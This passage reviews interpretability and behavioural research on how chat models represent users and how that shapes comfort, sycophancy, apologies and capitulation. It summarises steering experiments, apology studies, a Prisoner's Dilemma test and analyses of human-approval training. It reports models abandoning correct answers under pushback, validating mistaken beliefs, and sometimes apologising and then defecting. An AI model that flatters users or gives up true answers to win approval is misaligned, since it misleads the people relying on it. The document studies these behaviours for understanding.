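Steering had little effect on the overall quality of the replies, as measured by the reward model ArmoRM. At strengths up to 4 in either direction, the score fell by at most 0.008, or about 10 per cent. The researchers also trained probes directly on sycophancy ratings, and steering with these reduced the score by up to 0.03, or more than half. They regard this difference as a sign that assumptions are part of the causal path to sycophancy. The smaller loss in quality makes their method more practical, but it is only weak evidence for that causal claim, because an edit can do little damage for many reasons.

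ArmoRM's score also doesn't measure accuracy. Steering Llama-70B towards the assumption that the user knows more than the model made its factual answers less accurate. Otherwise, steering had small and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy. If the same holds for arithmetic, editing these assumptions would change how gently the chatbot speaks to the student more than it would change the total.

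### A belief about the user or a style of reply

These directions control how much comfort a model gives, but Cheng and colleagues warn that they may capture features of language rather than a belief about the user. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) shows that three open models have separate steering directions for three parts of an empathetic reply: acknowledging the person's feelings, interpreting their situation and asking a follow-up question. Each direction corresponds to something the reply does, so a researcher could make a chatbot more comforting without changing what it has inferred about the user.

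Cheng and colleagues trained their probes only on users' messages, so the directions they found cannot have come from examples of comforting replies. But people use much of the same vocabulary to describe distress and to respond to it, so a direction learned from descriptions of distress could still make comforting replies more likely.

A better test is whether steering also changes what the model states about the user. If an edit removes the belief that the student wants emotional support, the model should give her a lower score for it. Stated assumptions changed in the expected direction for 17 of Llama-70B's 27 probes and only 15 of Llama-8B's 36. Llama-8B is poor at stating assumptions even without steering, so its failures are harder to interpret than Llama-70B's. Llama-70B's results were weak for the assumptions that the user wants information and guidance and that the user knows more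 than the model. Yet steering towards "wants information and guidance" reduced validation with all three of Llama-70B's probes for that assumption. The edit reliably reduced comfort without reliably changing the stated belief, as one would expect from a change of style.

Emotional support was not among Llama-70B's weak dimensions, so the case for a genuine belief about the user is stronger there. Two changes to the experiment would help settle the question. The researchers steered the model while it was writing, which directly affects the wording of the reply. If they edited only the activations at the user's message, the edit could affect the reply only through the information that later tokens draw from that message. They could also follow the edit with a question that does not invite comfort, such as whether this user would prefer a worked solution or a few encouraging words. A style direction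 should make the answer warmer, while a belief about the user should change which option the model picks.

### What people expect from a chatbot

Even if models hold this belief, it may often be correct. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 48 pairs of messages matched by topic. One message in each pair hints at a wish for validation, like the one about feeling stupid, and the other asks for information, such as which skills the task requires. Participants were shown the messages as questions to either a person or an AI system and chose the main kind of support from three options: information, esteem (such as reassurance) or emotional support.

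For messages that hinted at a wish for validation, 94 per cent of the choices were esteem or emotional support when the question was for a person, compared with 58 per cent when it was for an AI. On 50 Reddit posts, the share fell from 68 to 54 per cent. The models' average score for validation-seeking was above 0.72 on both sets. For messages that asked for information, the recipient made almost no difference, with 80 per cent choosing information for a person and 77 per cent for an AI. The gap is therefore much larger for messages like the student's than for messages like the accountant's.

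The two groups answered slightly different questions. One group said what support the writer was seeking, while the other imagined writing the message and said what support they would expect. A second experiment fixed this by asking everyone about the writer's intentions and changing only whether the text was described as "a message" or "a user message to an AI". Participants again chose information and practical help more often when the message was to an AI.

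When a message hinted at a wish for validation, people still expected comfort from the AI 58 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent from a friend. A chatbot that comforts everyone who writes this way is therefore overconfident in assuming that they want comfort, though it is more often right than wrong.

### A model that thinks badly of its users

The belief that a user wants comfort does not seem to lead directly to comfort. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) produced a model that held this belief more strongly but did not give more comfort. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, policy briefs and forum threads about how people use AI. The documents for each copy covered the same 1,625 situations but gave users a different motive: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing their own legitimate goals or just finishing a task.

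They then gave each copy 300 requests for personal advice and used both prompts from Cheng and colleagues to elicit its assumptions before it replied. The copy given text about exploitative users rated people as more likely to be seeking validation and less likely to be seeking objectivity than the other models did, but its replies were the least sycophantic on validation, indirectness and framing.

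Its descriptions of users may explain why. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a cheaper car repair. The original model described a user who felt unappreciated and wanted balance in the relationship. The copy trained on exploitative users described someone using the negotiation "as a tool for emotional leverage". This copy's descriptions included words connected with manipulation, deception, coercion or taking advantage of others for 36 per cent of the requests, compared with at most 8 per cent for the other models.

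Kumar and colleagues also correlated each model's stated beliefs with the validation in its replies.

| Users in the training documents | Correlation between assumed need and validation |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.31 |
| Help others | 0.15 |
| Pursue their own legitimate goals | 0.34 |
| Just want the task done | 0.35 |
| Exploit others | −0.02 |

In the copy trained on exploitative users, validation was instead associated with the belief that the user was right, at 0.35, up from 0.28 in the original model. The paper is slightly unclear about which belief the table concerns. It compares the figures with the earlier result for emotional support, but emotional support is not among the four beliefs it lists. The closest is validation-seeking.

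The drop from 0.31 to −0.02 is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 300 requests each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06. Less variation in the scores could weaken the correlation, for instance if the model represented nearly every user as seeking validation, but halving their spread would reduce it only to about 0.16 if nothing else changed. A generally colder manner could not account for the result on its own, because it would lower every reply's rating without changing which users got the most comfort.

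The reply probably depends on both the user's assumed need for comfort and the assumed reason for it. People similarly console a friend who feels guilty but not someone they suspect of looking for an excuse, so the result fits conventional adaptation well. It counts against the simplest form of approval-directed tailoring, because a model that tailored its replies only to please these users should have given more validation to those it represented as seeking it.

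There are several reasons for caution. The original correlation of 0.31 was weak, corresponding to only about a tenth of the variation in validation. In their open-ended descriptions, the copy trained on exploitative users mentioned validation or reassurance for 17 per cent of the requests, compared with 27 per cent for the original model, which is the reverse of what their scores would suggest. The training also changed much more than the model's view of users. It raised the model's scores on a test of manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic traits and lowered ratings of its alignment. OLMo-3.1-32B also became less validating and less accepting of users' framing after the same training, so at least the lower sycophancy is not unique to Qwen.

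The correlations concern only what the models wrote about their users before replying. Kumar and colleagues could test whether the training changed how a model's belief about the user affects the comfort it offers by applying the emotional support direction to both the original model and the suspicious copy. If this made only the original more comforting, the copy would no longer be using the belief in the same way. If it had the same effect on both, the copy would still be using the belief as the original does, and something else would be making it less comforting.

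### The user's emotion and the model's own

A model could also comfort the student because it represents her as upset, without accounting for what she wants. Linear probes can identify emotions, including the user's perceived emotional state, from a model's activations. But *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) and *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) both caution that this does not show that those representations affect the reply.

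Emotion is harder to study than age or gender because the reply also has an emotional tone. If activations just before a comforting reply represent sadness, it might be the user's sadness or the tone of the sympathetic words the model is about to write. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, distinguished between these in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They use "emotion" to mean the model's representation of a concept such as fear, and do not claim that the model feels anything.

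Claude wrote dialogues in which a person and an AI each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited person and a melancholy AI. Because the two emotions varied independently, the researchers could find one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's. The current-speaker directions were almost the same whether the person or the AI was speaking, and they changed little when the researchers replaced the two with "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude therefore seems to represent the student's emotions with the current-speaker directions while it reads her message and with the other-speaker directions while it writes the apology, rather than with a special representation for the user.

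Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude the message "Hi, Claude." and steered its representation of the other speaker's emotion while it replied. Steering towards "nervous" produced "Don't worry, I'm here to help." Steering towards "afraid" produced an assurance that the user was safe. Steering towards "angry" made Claude say that it understood the user was upset and apologise for the inconvenience. When the researchers steered the representation of the current speaker's emotion instead, Claude expressed the emotion as its own, and with "afraid" it pleaded for help.

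Of these studies, this one comes closest to producing reassurance and an apology by editing only the user's represented emotion. The greeting contained no distress or complaint, so nothing in it could have triggered a stock phrase. However, the evidence consists of short examples rather than a count over many conversations. Some replies were also garbled. For example, steering towards "the other speaker is calm" led Claude to talk about people who insisted they were "just friends".

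The representation of the other speaker's emotion may also encode a reaction to it. Among the current speaker's emotions, the closest to an angry other speaker were "sorry" (with a cosine similarity of 0.36), "guilty" and "docile". The edit may therefore have made Claude more apologetic as well as making it believe that the user was angry. This explains the reassurance less well, because the closest emotions to a nervous other speaker were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated", yet Claude told the user not to worry.

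### Warmth before the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues also measured emotions in Claude's activations without steering. They used directions found from stories about characters with particular emotions. These directions mostly match those for the current speaker's emotions. Readings at the last token before the reply predicted the emotions in the reply better (correlation 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (0.59). Claude's activations therefore carry much of the reply's emotional tone before the reply begins.

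The reading for "loving" rose between the two points in all eight messages that the researchers compared. The users included one who had just lost a job, one who called Claude's last response useless, and one who had learned that honey never spoils. The warmth appeared for all of them, so it looks more like a default than a response to any particular user. It could explain why a chatbot sounds kind to everyone, but not why it comforts the student more than the accountant.

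Other readings did depend on the user's situation. In two otherwise identical messages, a user planning an anniversary party said the marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. Just before the reply, the reading for "happy" was much higher with "really good", so a single early word had affected the tone Claude was preparing.

The readings do not always match what the user feels, even when taken during the user's own message. When someone wrote that they felt great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the reading for "terrified" rose. A probe that found fear in this message would have detected Claude's assessment of the danger, not the user's mood. A study of whether distress leads to comfort would need to use the directions for the other speaker's emotions and include messages in which the user's mood does not match the seriousness of the situation.

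### Comfort, sycophancy and harshness

Sofroniew and colleagues then steered Claude's own represented emotions while users made claims that were very unlikely to be true. Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering toward "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

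In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was scared to keep painting them. Without steering, Claude replied that people notice coincidences, but added that the fear was real and worth addressing. When steered strongly towards "loving", it called the paintings a "gift" and suggested painting hopeful scenes instead. When steered equally strongly the other way, it rejected the idea more bluntly and didn't mention the fear. The unsteered reply shows that a model can comfort someone without accepting what they say, which neither steered reply did. Sofroniew and colleagues think that training might teach models to disagree warmly.

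These edits changed how much comfort Claude gave by changing the emotion it expressed, with no deliberate change to its representation of the user. The emotional support direction that Cheng and colleagues found in Llama could work the same way if it overlaps with a direction for warmth. To check, researchers could find the emotional support and "loving" directions in one model, subtract from the first its component along the second, and steer with the remainder. If validation still rose, the increase would be much harder to attribute to a warmer tone.

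## Apologies after a user objects

In the invoice example, the chatbot's total is wrong, so it should apologise. Most research on objections instead covers cases where the chatbot was right. Alnasser and colleagues had 14 models answer 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. The questions were split equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. About 96 per cent of the first answers to the factual questions were correct.

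The researchers then objected to each answer with scripted messages. An objection could dispute the claim itself, the evidence for it, the model's competence, its agreement with established knowledge, its right to give advice or the safety of that advice. Each type came in mild, medium and strong wording. "I don't think that's quite right" was a mild factual objection, and "That's completely false" was a strong one. The design produced 32,340 replies.

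Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled whether each reply contained an explicit apology and what happened to the original claim. Across 320 replies, it matched a human expert's labels 97 per cent of the time for apologies but only 71 per cent for claims. Two human experts agreed with each other about claims 69 per cent of the time, largely because a softened claim is hard to tell from an unchanged one.

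### Apologising without giving way

As noted earlier, about a third of the replies (32.7 per cent) contained an apology, and 58.7 per cent of those still kept the original claim. The models kept 65.0 per cent of claims overall. From these figures one can work out how often they apologised when they kept a claim and when they changed it:

P(apology | claim kept) = 0.327 × 0.587 / 0.650 = 0.30

P(apology | claim changed) = 0.327 × 0.413 / 0.350 = 0.39

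An apology was only 9 percentage points more likely when a model gave ground.

Models differ in how often they keep a claim after apologising, mostly because some give way more readily than others whether or not they apologise. When they apologised, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 kept their claims more than 85 per cent of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave way more than half the time. Overall, Grok and the Qwen models kept 90 per cent or more of their claims, while Haiku, Llama and Gemma kept only 34 to 41 per cent.

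When a user told one model that its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall seemed incorrect, it replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." The model's original date was correct, and the reply repeated it. The apology makes sense as a stock phrase triggered by any objection, but not as a result of the model assessing its own answer. The study's best evidence for stock phrasing is that whether models apologised was only weakly linked to whether they changed their answers.

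The simplest version of that explanation cannot account for why models apologised nearly twice as often after strong objections as after mild ones. Random variation in wording probably contributed little to the difference. When the researchers repeated 18 strong scenarios five times on three small models, the wording varied but the apology label was 96 to 99 per cent stable. Something in the message evidently affects whether a model apologises.

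Strong objections could prompt more apologies even if the model infers nothing about the user. Their harsher words could trigger a stock phrase. They also make a more serious accusation, since "That's completely false" asserts an error that the mild version only suggests. A polite person might apologise more readily for a more serious accusation, even if the accuser were calm. The scripts don't mention the user's age, job or feelings, and the researchers did not check whether the models represented users who objected strongly as angrier.

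There is some reason to think that a model's representation of the user could shape its apologies. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude's representation of the other speaker towards "angry", Claude apologised to a user who had only said hello. An approval-seeking model would also be expected to apologise more to an angry user. A better comparison would keep the accusation the same and change who is upset, as in "That's completely false, and I'm furious" and "That's completely false, and my boss is furious". If the first message produced more apologies, the words "false" and "furious" alone could not explain the difference.

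### Apologies between agents

An apology can also be judged by what the model does afterwards. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two copies of the same model were told the supposed outcome of the previous round. Each decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose whether to cooperate. The table shows how often the first copy cooperated after apologising. Where the paper gives it, the figure for trials without an apology is in brackets.

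| Previous round | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It defected and its partner cooperated | 73% (41%) | 96% | 99% | 48% |
| Both defected | 79% (51%) | 100% | 99% | 49% (94%) |
| It cooperated and its partner defected | 48% (68%) | Rarely apologised | Rarely apologised | 20% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise, and they nearly always cooperated afterwards. Claude was more likely to cooperate after apologising for its own defection, but less likely to after apologising when its partner had defected. Mistral was about half as likely to cooperate after mutual defection if it had apologised. Ufeoshi and colleagues treat these as associations rather than effects of apologising, because the models chose when to apologise.

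Claude's apologies also depended on its partner's conduct. After defecting against a cooperative partner, Claude apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both had apologised in the previous round, and 23 per cent if only Claude had. This looks like conventional adaptation, since people may also stop apologising to someone who never apologises back. However, the prompt stated the partner's conduct, so Claude did not have to infer it.

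Mistral's apologies look much more like stock phrasing. In the paper's printed examples from a second experiment, it wrote "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation" both after defecting and after being the one who had cooperated, when it had nothing to regret. It then defected in all 30 trials of that kind.

In that experiment, an apologising model could also take on some of its partner's penalty, but models that did so did not always cooperate afterwards. Mistral took on part of the penalty in all 30 trials where it had defected against a cooperative partner, but cooperated in only 18 of the rounds that followed. Claude did so in 14 of its 30 trials and cooperated after five of them. GPT-5.5 did so in 29 and cooperated after all of them.

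When Claude apologised and then defected, misunderstanding is at least as likely an explanation as deliberate deception, because Claude confused the two options in some messages and at times proposed mutual defection as a way to "cooperate". The setting also differs from a chat with a user, since the partner was another copy of the model and the prompt included an explicit question about whether to apologise.

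### Capitulation inside the model

More is known about the internal causes of capitulation (abandoning a correct answer because the user objected). In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions about common misconceptions and then objected, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained linear probes to distinguish replies that dropped the original answer from replies that kept it, and used the probes' weights to steer the models.

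The most accurate probes again gave poor directions for steering. One probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6 per cent accurate, but steering Gemma along residual-stream directions did little to reduce capitulation. Steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers worked better. The table shows the share of correct answers that the models abandoned.

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
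|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

A random direction reduced capitulation in Llama by 9 points, so about a third of the 27-point improvement may be a general effect of disturbing the model.

The attention heads whose probes were most accurate attended strongly to the user's objection and to the model's own concession, such as "My apologies". A model usually apologizes before giving its second answer, and a changed answer naturally follows "My apologies", so the apology could help cause the capitulation. Attention patterns alone cannot establish this. Researchers could test it by starting some replies with an apology and others without one, then comparing the number of wrong answers.

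Some of the steered replies suggest that apologising and giving in can be separated. Gemma had correctly said that Tyrannosaurus rex lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus. When the user objected, it apologised and changed its answer. With steering, it still wrote "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", but then gave the correct answer. In an example about iron maidens, steering also corrected the answer but left the apology in place. These are a few selected examples, and Genadi and colleagues did not count apologies. If the pattern is general, though, an edit that stops a model from giving in may leave its apologies unchanged.

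Other results suggest caution about directions for capitulation. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for one in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, using activations from just before the second answer. In a pilot with 52 replies, a direction in Qwen seemed to predict capitulation well (AUC 0.81), but on questions left out of the fitting, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely above chance. With 1,536 numbers in each activation and so few examples, the method could separate almost any two groups it was fitted to. With more data, the best AUCs on left-out questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, although the same method got a perfect score at detecting whether the user had objected.

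Model size may partly explain the difference from the 99.6 per cent that Genadi and colleagues report. Their choice of comparison probably matters too, because they contrast exchanges in which the user's words are the same and only the second answer differs. Their probes must then be reading activations that already reflect the reply, and recognising that a model has given in is much easier than predicting it.

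Aamir and Bin Adil also compared a plain objection with an upset one, "That answer really upsets me". Llama abandoned more of its correct answers after the upset message (52.4 per cent) than after the plain one (37.8 per cent), while Qwen abandoned fewer (37.7 per cent compared with 49.7 per cent). Both differences were statistically significant. An upset user may therefore make one model more likely to give in and another less likely. The judge ignored apologies, so the study does not show whether they followed the same pattern.

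### A steering direction built from concessions

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compared three directions for steering capitulation in a version of OLMo-3-7B from before its preference training. The best one was the average difference in activations between paired replies to the same objection, where one reply conceded (for example, "You're right, I apologize for the mistake. The answer is C.") and the other stood firm (for example, "I disagree; I'm confident in my previous response. The answer is B.").

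Steering along this direction could raise the share of answers that changed after an objection to 90 per cent or lower it to zero. Steering along a random direction never lowered the share below 43 per cent. The replies also stayed more coherent than with the other two directions. One of those two came from pairs that contained only the answer letters, so adding the wording of concession or confidence to the pairs made the direction more effective. This may be because capitulation in this model is closely tied to the language of conceding, or simply because longer replies give a less noisy average.

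In a later experiment, the researchers built a direction from the model's own behaviour by comparing 2,217 conversations in which it gave in with 2,489 in which it held firm. They tested this direction on new replies, using only the words before the answer letter, and it distinguished openings such as "I stand corrected" from openings such as "I disagree" with an AUC of 0.98. The direction for changing an answer therefore overlaps heavily with the direction for wording that signals a change.

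The replies used to derive the first direction combine an apology, agreement with the user and a new answer, so the direction may not represent apology alone. To isolate the apology, researchers could contrast "I apologise, but the answer is still B" with "The answer is still B". Models readily produce replies of the first kind. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, about 19 per cent of all replies contained an apology but kept the original claim.

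### The model's behaviour and the user's traits

The directions for capitulation represent what the model does rather than who the user is. Fel and colleagues subtracted the activations for a firm reply from those for a concession to the same user's objection, so most of the information about that user cancelled out. The direction from real conversations isolates the model's behavior less well, because the model may have given in more often to some of the 17 scripted objections than to others, which could leave traces of the user's wording.

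If the user model affects capitulation at all, the route is

message → user model → tendency to give in → reply.

Steering along a capitulation direction changes the third step, so it can show that this step controls the reply, but not whether the model's representation of the user influences that step. The emotion steering in *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) has the same limitation because it shifts the model's own represented emotion, not its representation of the user's emotion.

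Llama-2-13b gave in more often when steered towards representing the user as educated, which is some evidence for the earlier link. A follow-up could edit the model's representation of the user's education or mood and measure how far the activations move along the capitulation direction before the reply begins. If the apology changed but the activations did not move in that direction, the user model would be affecting the apology by another route.

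### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed a chat model's internal representation of a user's trait or mood and then counted the model's apologies, though several have included parts of this design.

*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) is the closest match for the measurement. The researchers tested eight models that take spoken requests, recording each of 353 tasks with neutral or frustrated wording and in a neutral or frustrated voice. They also asked each model whether the speaker sounded frustrated, and few other studies of the user's tone have done this. When the voice was neutral, the models labelled 40 to 75 per cent of the frustrated wordings as frustrated. When the wording was neutral, they labelled at most 3 per cent of the frustrated voices as frustrated, although human listeners heard frustration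 in 56 per cent of the excerpts they judged.

For 89 tasks with longer answers, Luo and colleagues counted replies containing any of a list of conciliatory phrases, including "sorry", "I understand" and "no worries". Frustrated wording did not detectably change the share of such replies in any model. The models appear to have represented the user's frustration without that representation affecting their use of these phrases.

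The result is weaker than it looks. The models had made no mistake, so there was little to apologise for, and conciliatory phrases appeared in only 1 to 8 per cent of replies to neutral requests. With only 89 tasks, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Doubao's rate was 4.5 per cent with neutral wording, and the data are compatible with a rise of up to 9 percentage points, which would triple that rate. Asking whether the speaker sounds frustrated may also have produced a judgment that the model had not made during the task.

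For the voice, the researchers applied linear probes to the activations of the two models with public parameters. In the layers that process sound, the probes could partly distinguish the frustrated voice from the neutral one, with accuracies of 0.67 and 0.69 (chance is 0.5). By the time the models began to answer, accuracy had fallen to 0.61 in one model and to chance in the other. Information about the user's mood can evidently fade before it reaches the reply. The researchers did not edit the activations.

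The table compares this study with others that come close.

| Study | Edits the represented user | The user objects to an answer | Counts apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Yes, the user's emotion | No | No, gives single examples |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, whether the user wants comfort | No | No, rates validation |
| Llama-2-13b experiment | Yes, the user's education | Yes | No, counts capitulation |
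| Luo and colleagues | No | No | Yes, together with other conciliatory phrases |
| Alnasser and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

Sofroniew and colleagues come closest, because they changed the model's representation of the other speaker's emotion and the model apologized. But this was a single apology in reply to a greeting, so it does not show what happens after a real mistake.

Researchers could combine the existing parts. They could take the scripted objections from Alnasser and colleagues, add cases in which the chatbot's first answer is wrong, and edit the user's represented mood while keeping the text fixed, as in the worked example of mediation. The 2,310 scenarios would be enough for a fairly precise answer. If a model apologised in about a third of them, the standard error of the difference between edited and unedited replies would be

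√(2 × 0.33 × 0.67 / 2,310) = 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points, treating the replies as independent. Many scenarios share a question, so the true uncertainty could differ, but an effect of 5 points should be detectable.

Such an experiment should record whether the model apologised, what kind of apology it gave, and whether it kept its answer. *Who's Sorry Now*, a 2025 study of chatbot apologies, distinguishes rote, empathic and explanatory apologies, and editing the model's representation of the user's mood might turn a rote apology into an empathic one without changing the number of apologies. Whether the model kept its answer matters because conceding and apologising tend to occur together, so an edit that made the model concede more often could seem to affect its apologies directly.

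## What training on human approval rewards

If chat models tailor their apologies to win approval, they probably learned to do so in training. Training on approval can teach a model to apologise differently to the student and the accountant only if a different apology scores best with each of them. Otherwise, the model learns only which wording pleases people on average.

### Whose approval

Approval can come from the current user, the average rater or an automated grader, and a model would sometimes behave differently depending on whose approval it aimed for.

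| Target | Who or what judges the reply | What the model has to predict | Would the student and the accountant get different apologies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user | The student herself, for example with a thumbs-up | What she in particular will like | Yes, if their tastes seem to differ |
| Average rater | People who compare replies to many conversations | What raters tend to choose in a conversation like this one | Only if raters favour different apologies for them |
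| Automated grader | A reward model, a set of tests, or a chat model with scoring instructions | What will score well | Only if the score depends on the user |

A model has to represent the current user's tastes only if it aims to please that user. It could instead aim to please human raters or an automated grader, though these targets can overlap. Some raters chat with the model themselves, so they are also its users, and a reward model trained on raters' choices is an automated grader that imitates them.

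### Which apologies people prefer

*Who's Sorry Now* provides direct evidence of which apologies people prefer on average. Its 162 participants read three exchanges between a chatbot and a fictional user, Alice. The chatbot suggested stereotypically female careers, cited an article that did not exist, and got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies, each followed by the same correction. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry." The explanatory one added a cause, such as an overlooked time zone, and the empathic one acknowledged the harm or inconvenience to Alice.

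Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall and for the wrong time, the mistake most like the chatbot's wrong total. They preferred empathic apologies for the gender bias. Rote apologies ranked last in all three cases, although no difference was statistically significant for the invented article.

This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots use short stock apologies because raters like them. A model trained on these choices would more likely explain its mistake to everyone. But every option contained an apology, so the study didn't test whether people prefer an apology to a plain correction. In ordinary preference data, the two replies being compared also differ in many other ways, and models may keep giving a bland "sorry" because it seldom determines which reply raters choose.

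Tastes also varied between participants. Those who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, with a coefficient of 0.141 per point on a seven-point scale. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top therefore multiplies the odds by

e^(6 × 0.141) = 2.3,

which would raise a 40 per cent chance of choosing the empathic apology to 61 per cent. Participants who wanted to understand and control chatbots were more likely to choose explanations.

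A chatbot that could detect these traits would please more people by varying its apologies. However, the traits belonged to the participants, not to Alice. Her messages were the same for everyone, so a reward model trained on these choices could not learn which readers liked which apology. The exchanges were also emotionally neutral, so the study does not show whether people prefer a softer apology when the user is upset.

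### If the reward ignores the user

A reward that ignores the user cannot directly reward tailoring. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) writes the reward for a reply y to a prompt x as r(x, y). Suppose the user is either upset or calm, and the apology is either soft or plain. The reward for treating the two users differently is

T = [r(upset, soft) − r(upset, plain)] − [r(calm, soft) − r(calm, plain)].

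If raters judge only the wording, the two brackets are equal and T is zero. Training then makes soft apologies either more common or less common for all users.

The two users may still end up with different apologies. Developers usually maximise the reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point, which is also how *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* sets up the problem. In the standard solution, training multiplies the original odds of a soft apology over a plain one by

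exp([r(x, soft) − r(x, plain)] / β),

where β is the strength of the limit. When T is zero, this factor is the same for both users. Suppose the starting model gives a soft apology to 50 per cent of upset users and 20 per cent of calm ones, and the factor is 4. The shares rise to 80 and 50 per cent, so the gap is still 30 points. The model would have learned the difference before preference training, perhaps from human conversation, and the reward would have preserved it without ever favouring it. A chatbot that is gentler with upset users is therefore weak evidence that its training rewarded tailoring.

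Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested how much reward models respond to a description of a person. Elle took questions from American opinion surveys and converted each reward model's scores for the possible answers into a distribution of opinions. Each question was then preceded by a demographic description in one of three forms: a short autobiography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question with its answer. If the reward models had used the description, the distribution should have moved closer to the opinions of real people in that group.

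The descriptions had statistically significant effects that Elle calls small, with effect sizes of 0.086 for the autobiography, 0.148 for the instruction and 0.064 for the survey question. Most of the models matched the groups better without any description.

T therefore seems to be close to zero in these reward models for demographic traits and political or social opinions. The models were open, and Elle gathered most of the data in 2024. The test also did not include comforting replies. A user's statement that she is a woman might not change a reward model's score for an opinion on taxes, while "I'm freaking out" might raise its score for a soft apology.

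### Preferences collected in context

The reward model scores a reply using the whole conversation, including whatever it reveals about the user, so training can reward a chatbot for matching its apology to the user. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are upset and half are calm, and all of them choose between a soft and a plain apology. Upset users choose the soft one 70 per cent of the time, and calm users 40 per cent. The best single apology for everyone would be the soft one, which users would prefer 55 per cent of the time. Giving upset users the soft apology and calm users the plain one would raise that to 65 per cent.

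If a user's distressed wording helps predict which reply people choose, a reward model trained on those choices will learn to use that wording, even if nobody designed the model to take the user into account.

The best-known evidence that people's choices between replies depend on the user comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published collection of crowdworkers' choices, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected a reply's chance of being chosen. No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthful replies were also more likely to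 be chosen.

Whether a reply matches a user's beliefs depends on what that user wrote, so crowdworkers' choices do reward some tailoring to the user. But this tailoring needs only a very simple user model. A chatbot could earn the reward by repeating an opinion from the user's latest message, without inferring anything about the person's age, mood or need for comfort.

More recently, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) rated how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human choices between replies. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. In the remaining cases, the two replies were equally agreeable.

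| Collection | Who chose | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Preferred reply was less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that raters reward flattery in all contexts.

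Their results for mistaken claims about morality or relationships are more relevant to reassurance. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The Chatbot Arena voters may have been more indulgent because they were judging replies to their own messages. But the two collections also differ in their conversations, instructions and raters, so the comparison cannot isolate that cause.

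The preference for agreeable replies was also stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement, which suggests that T is not zero for every trait. Fourteen chat models showed a similar pattern, agreeing inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of test messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 per cent from users who seemed open to it. Preference training may have taught the models this, but they could also have learned it from people, who often avoid contradicting someone who clearly doesn't want to be contradicted.

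Inappropriate agreement also rose, by 7 points, when the models read a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message written for that persona, but it hardly changed when the profile described someone else. The rise ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A matching profile may have helped the models predict what the user wanted to hear, but it may also have made the user's claim seem more reasonable.

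Reward models can also respond to what users say they want. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, adding a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for truthful replies and the assistant agreed. The reward model then selected less sycophantic replies. This contrasts with Elle's finding, probably because a request for truthful replies is directly about the reply, whereas a user's sex or income is only a hint.

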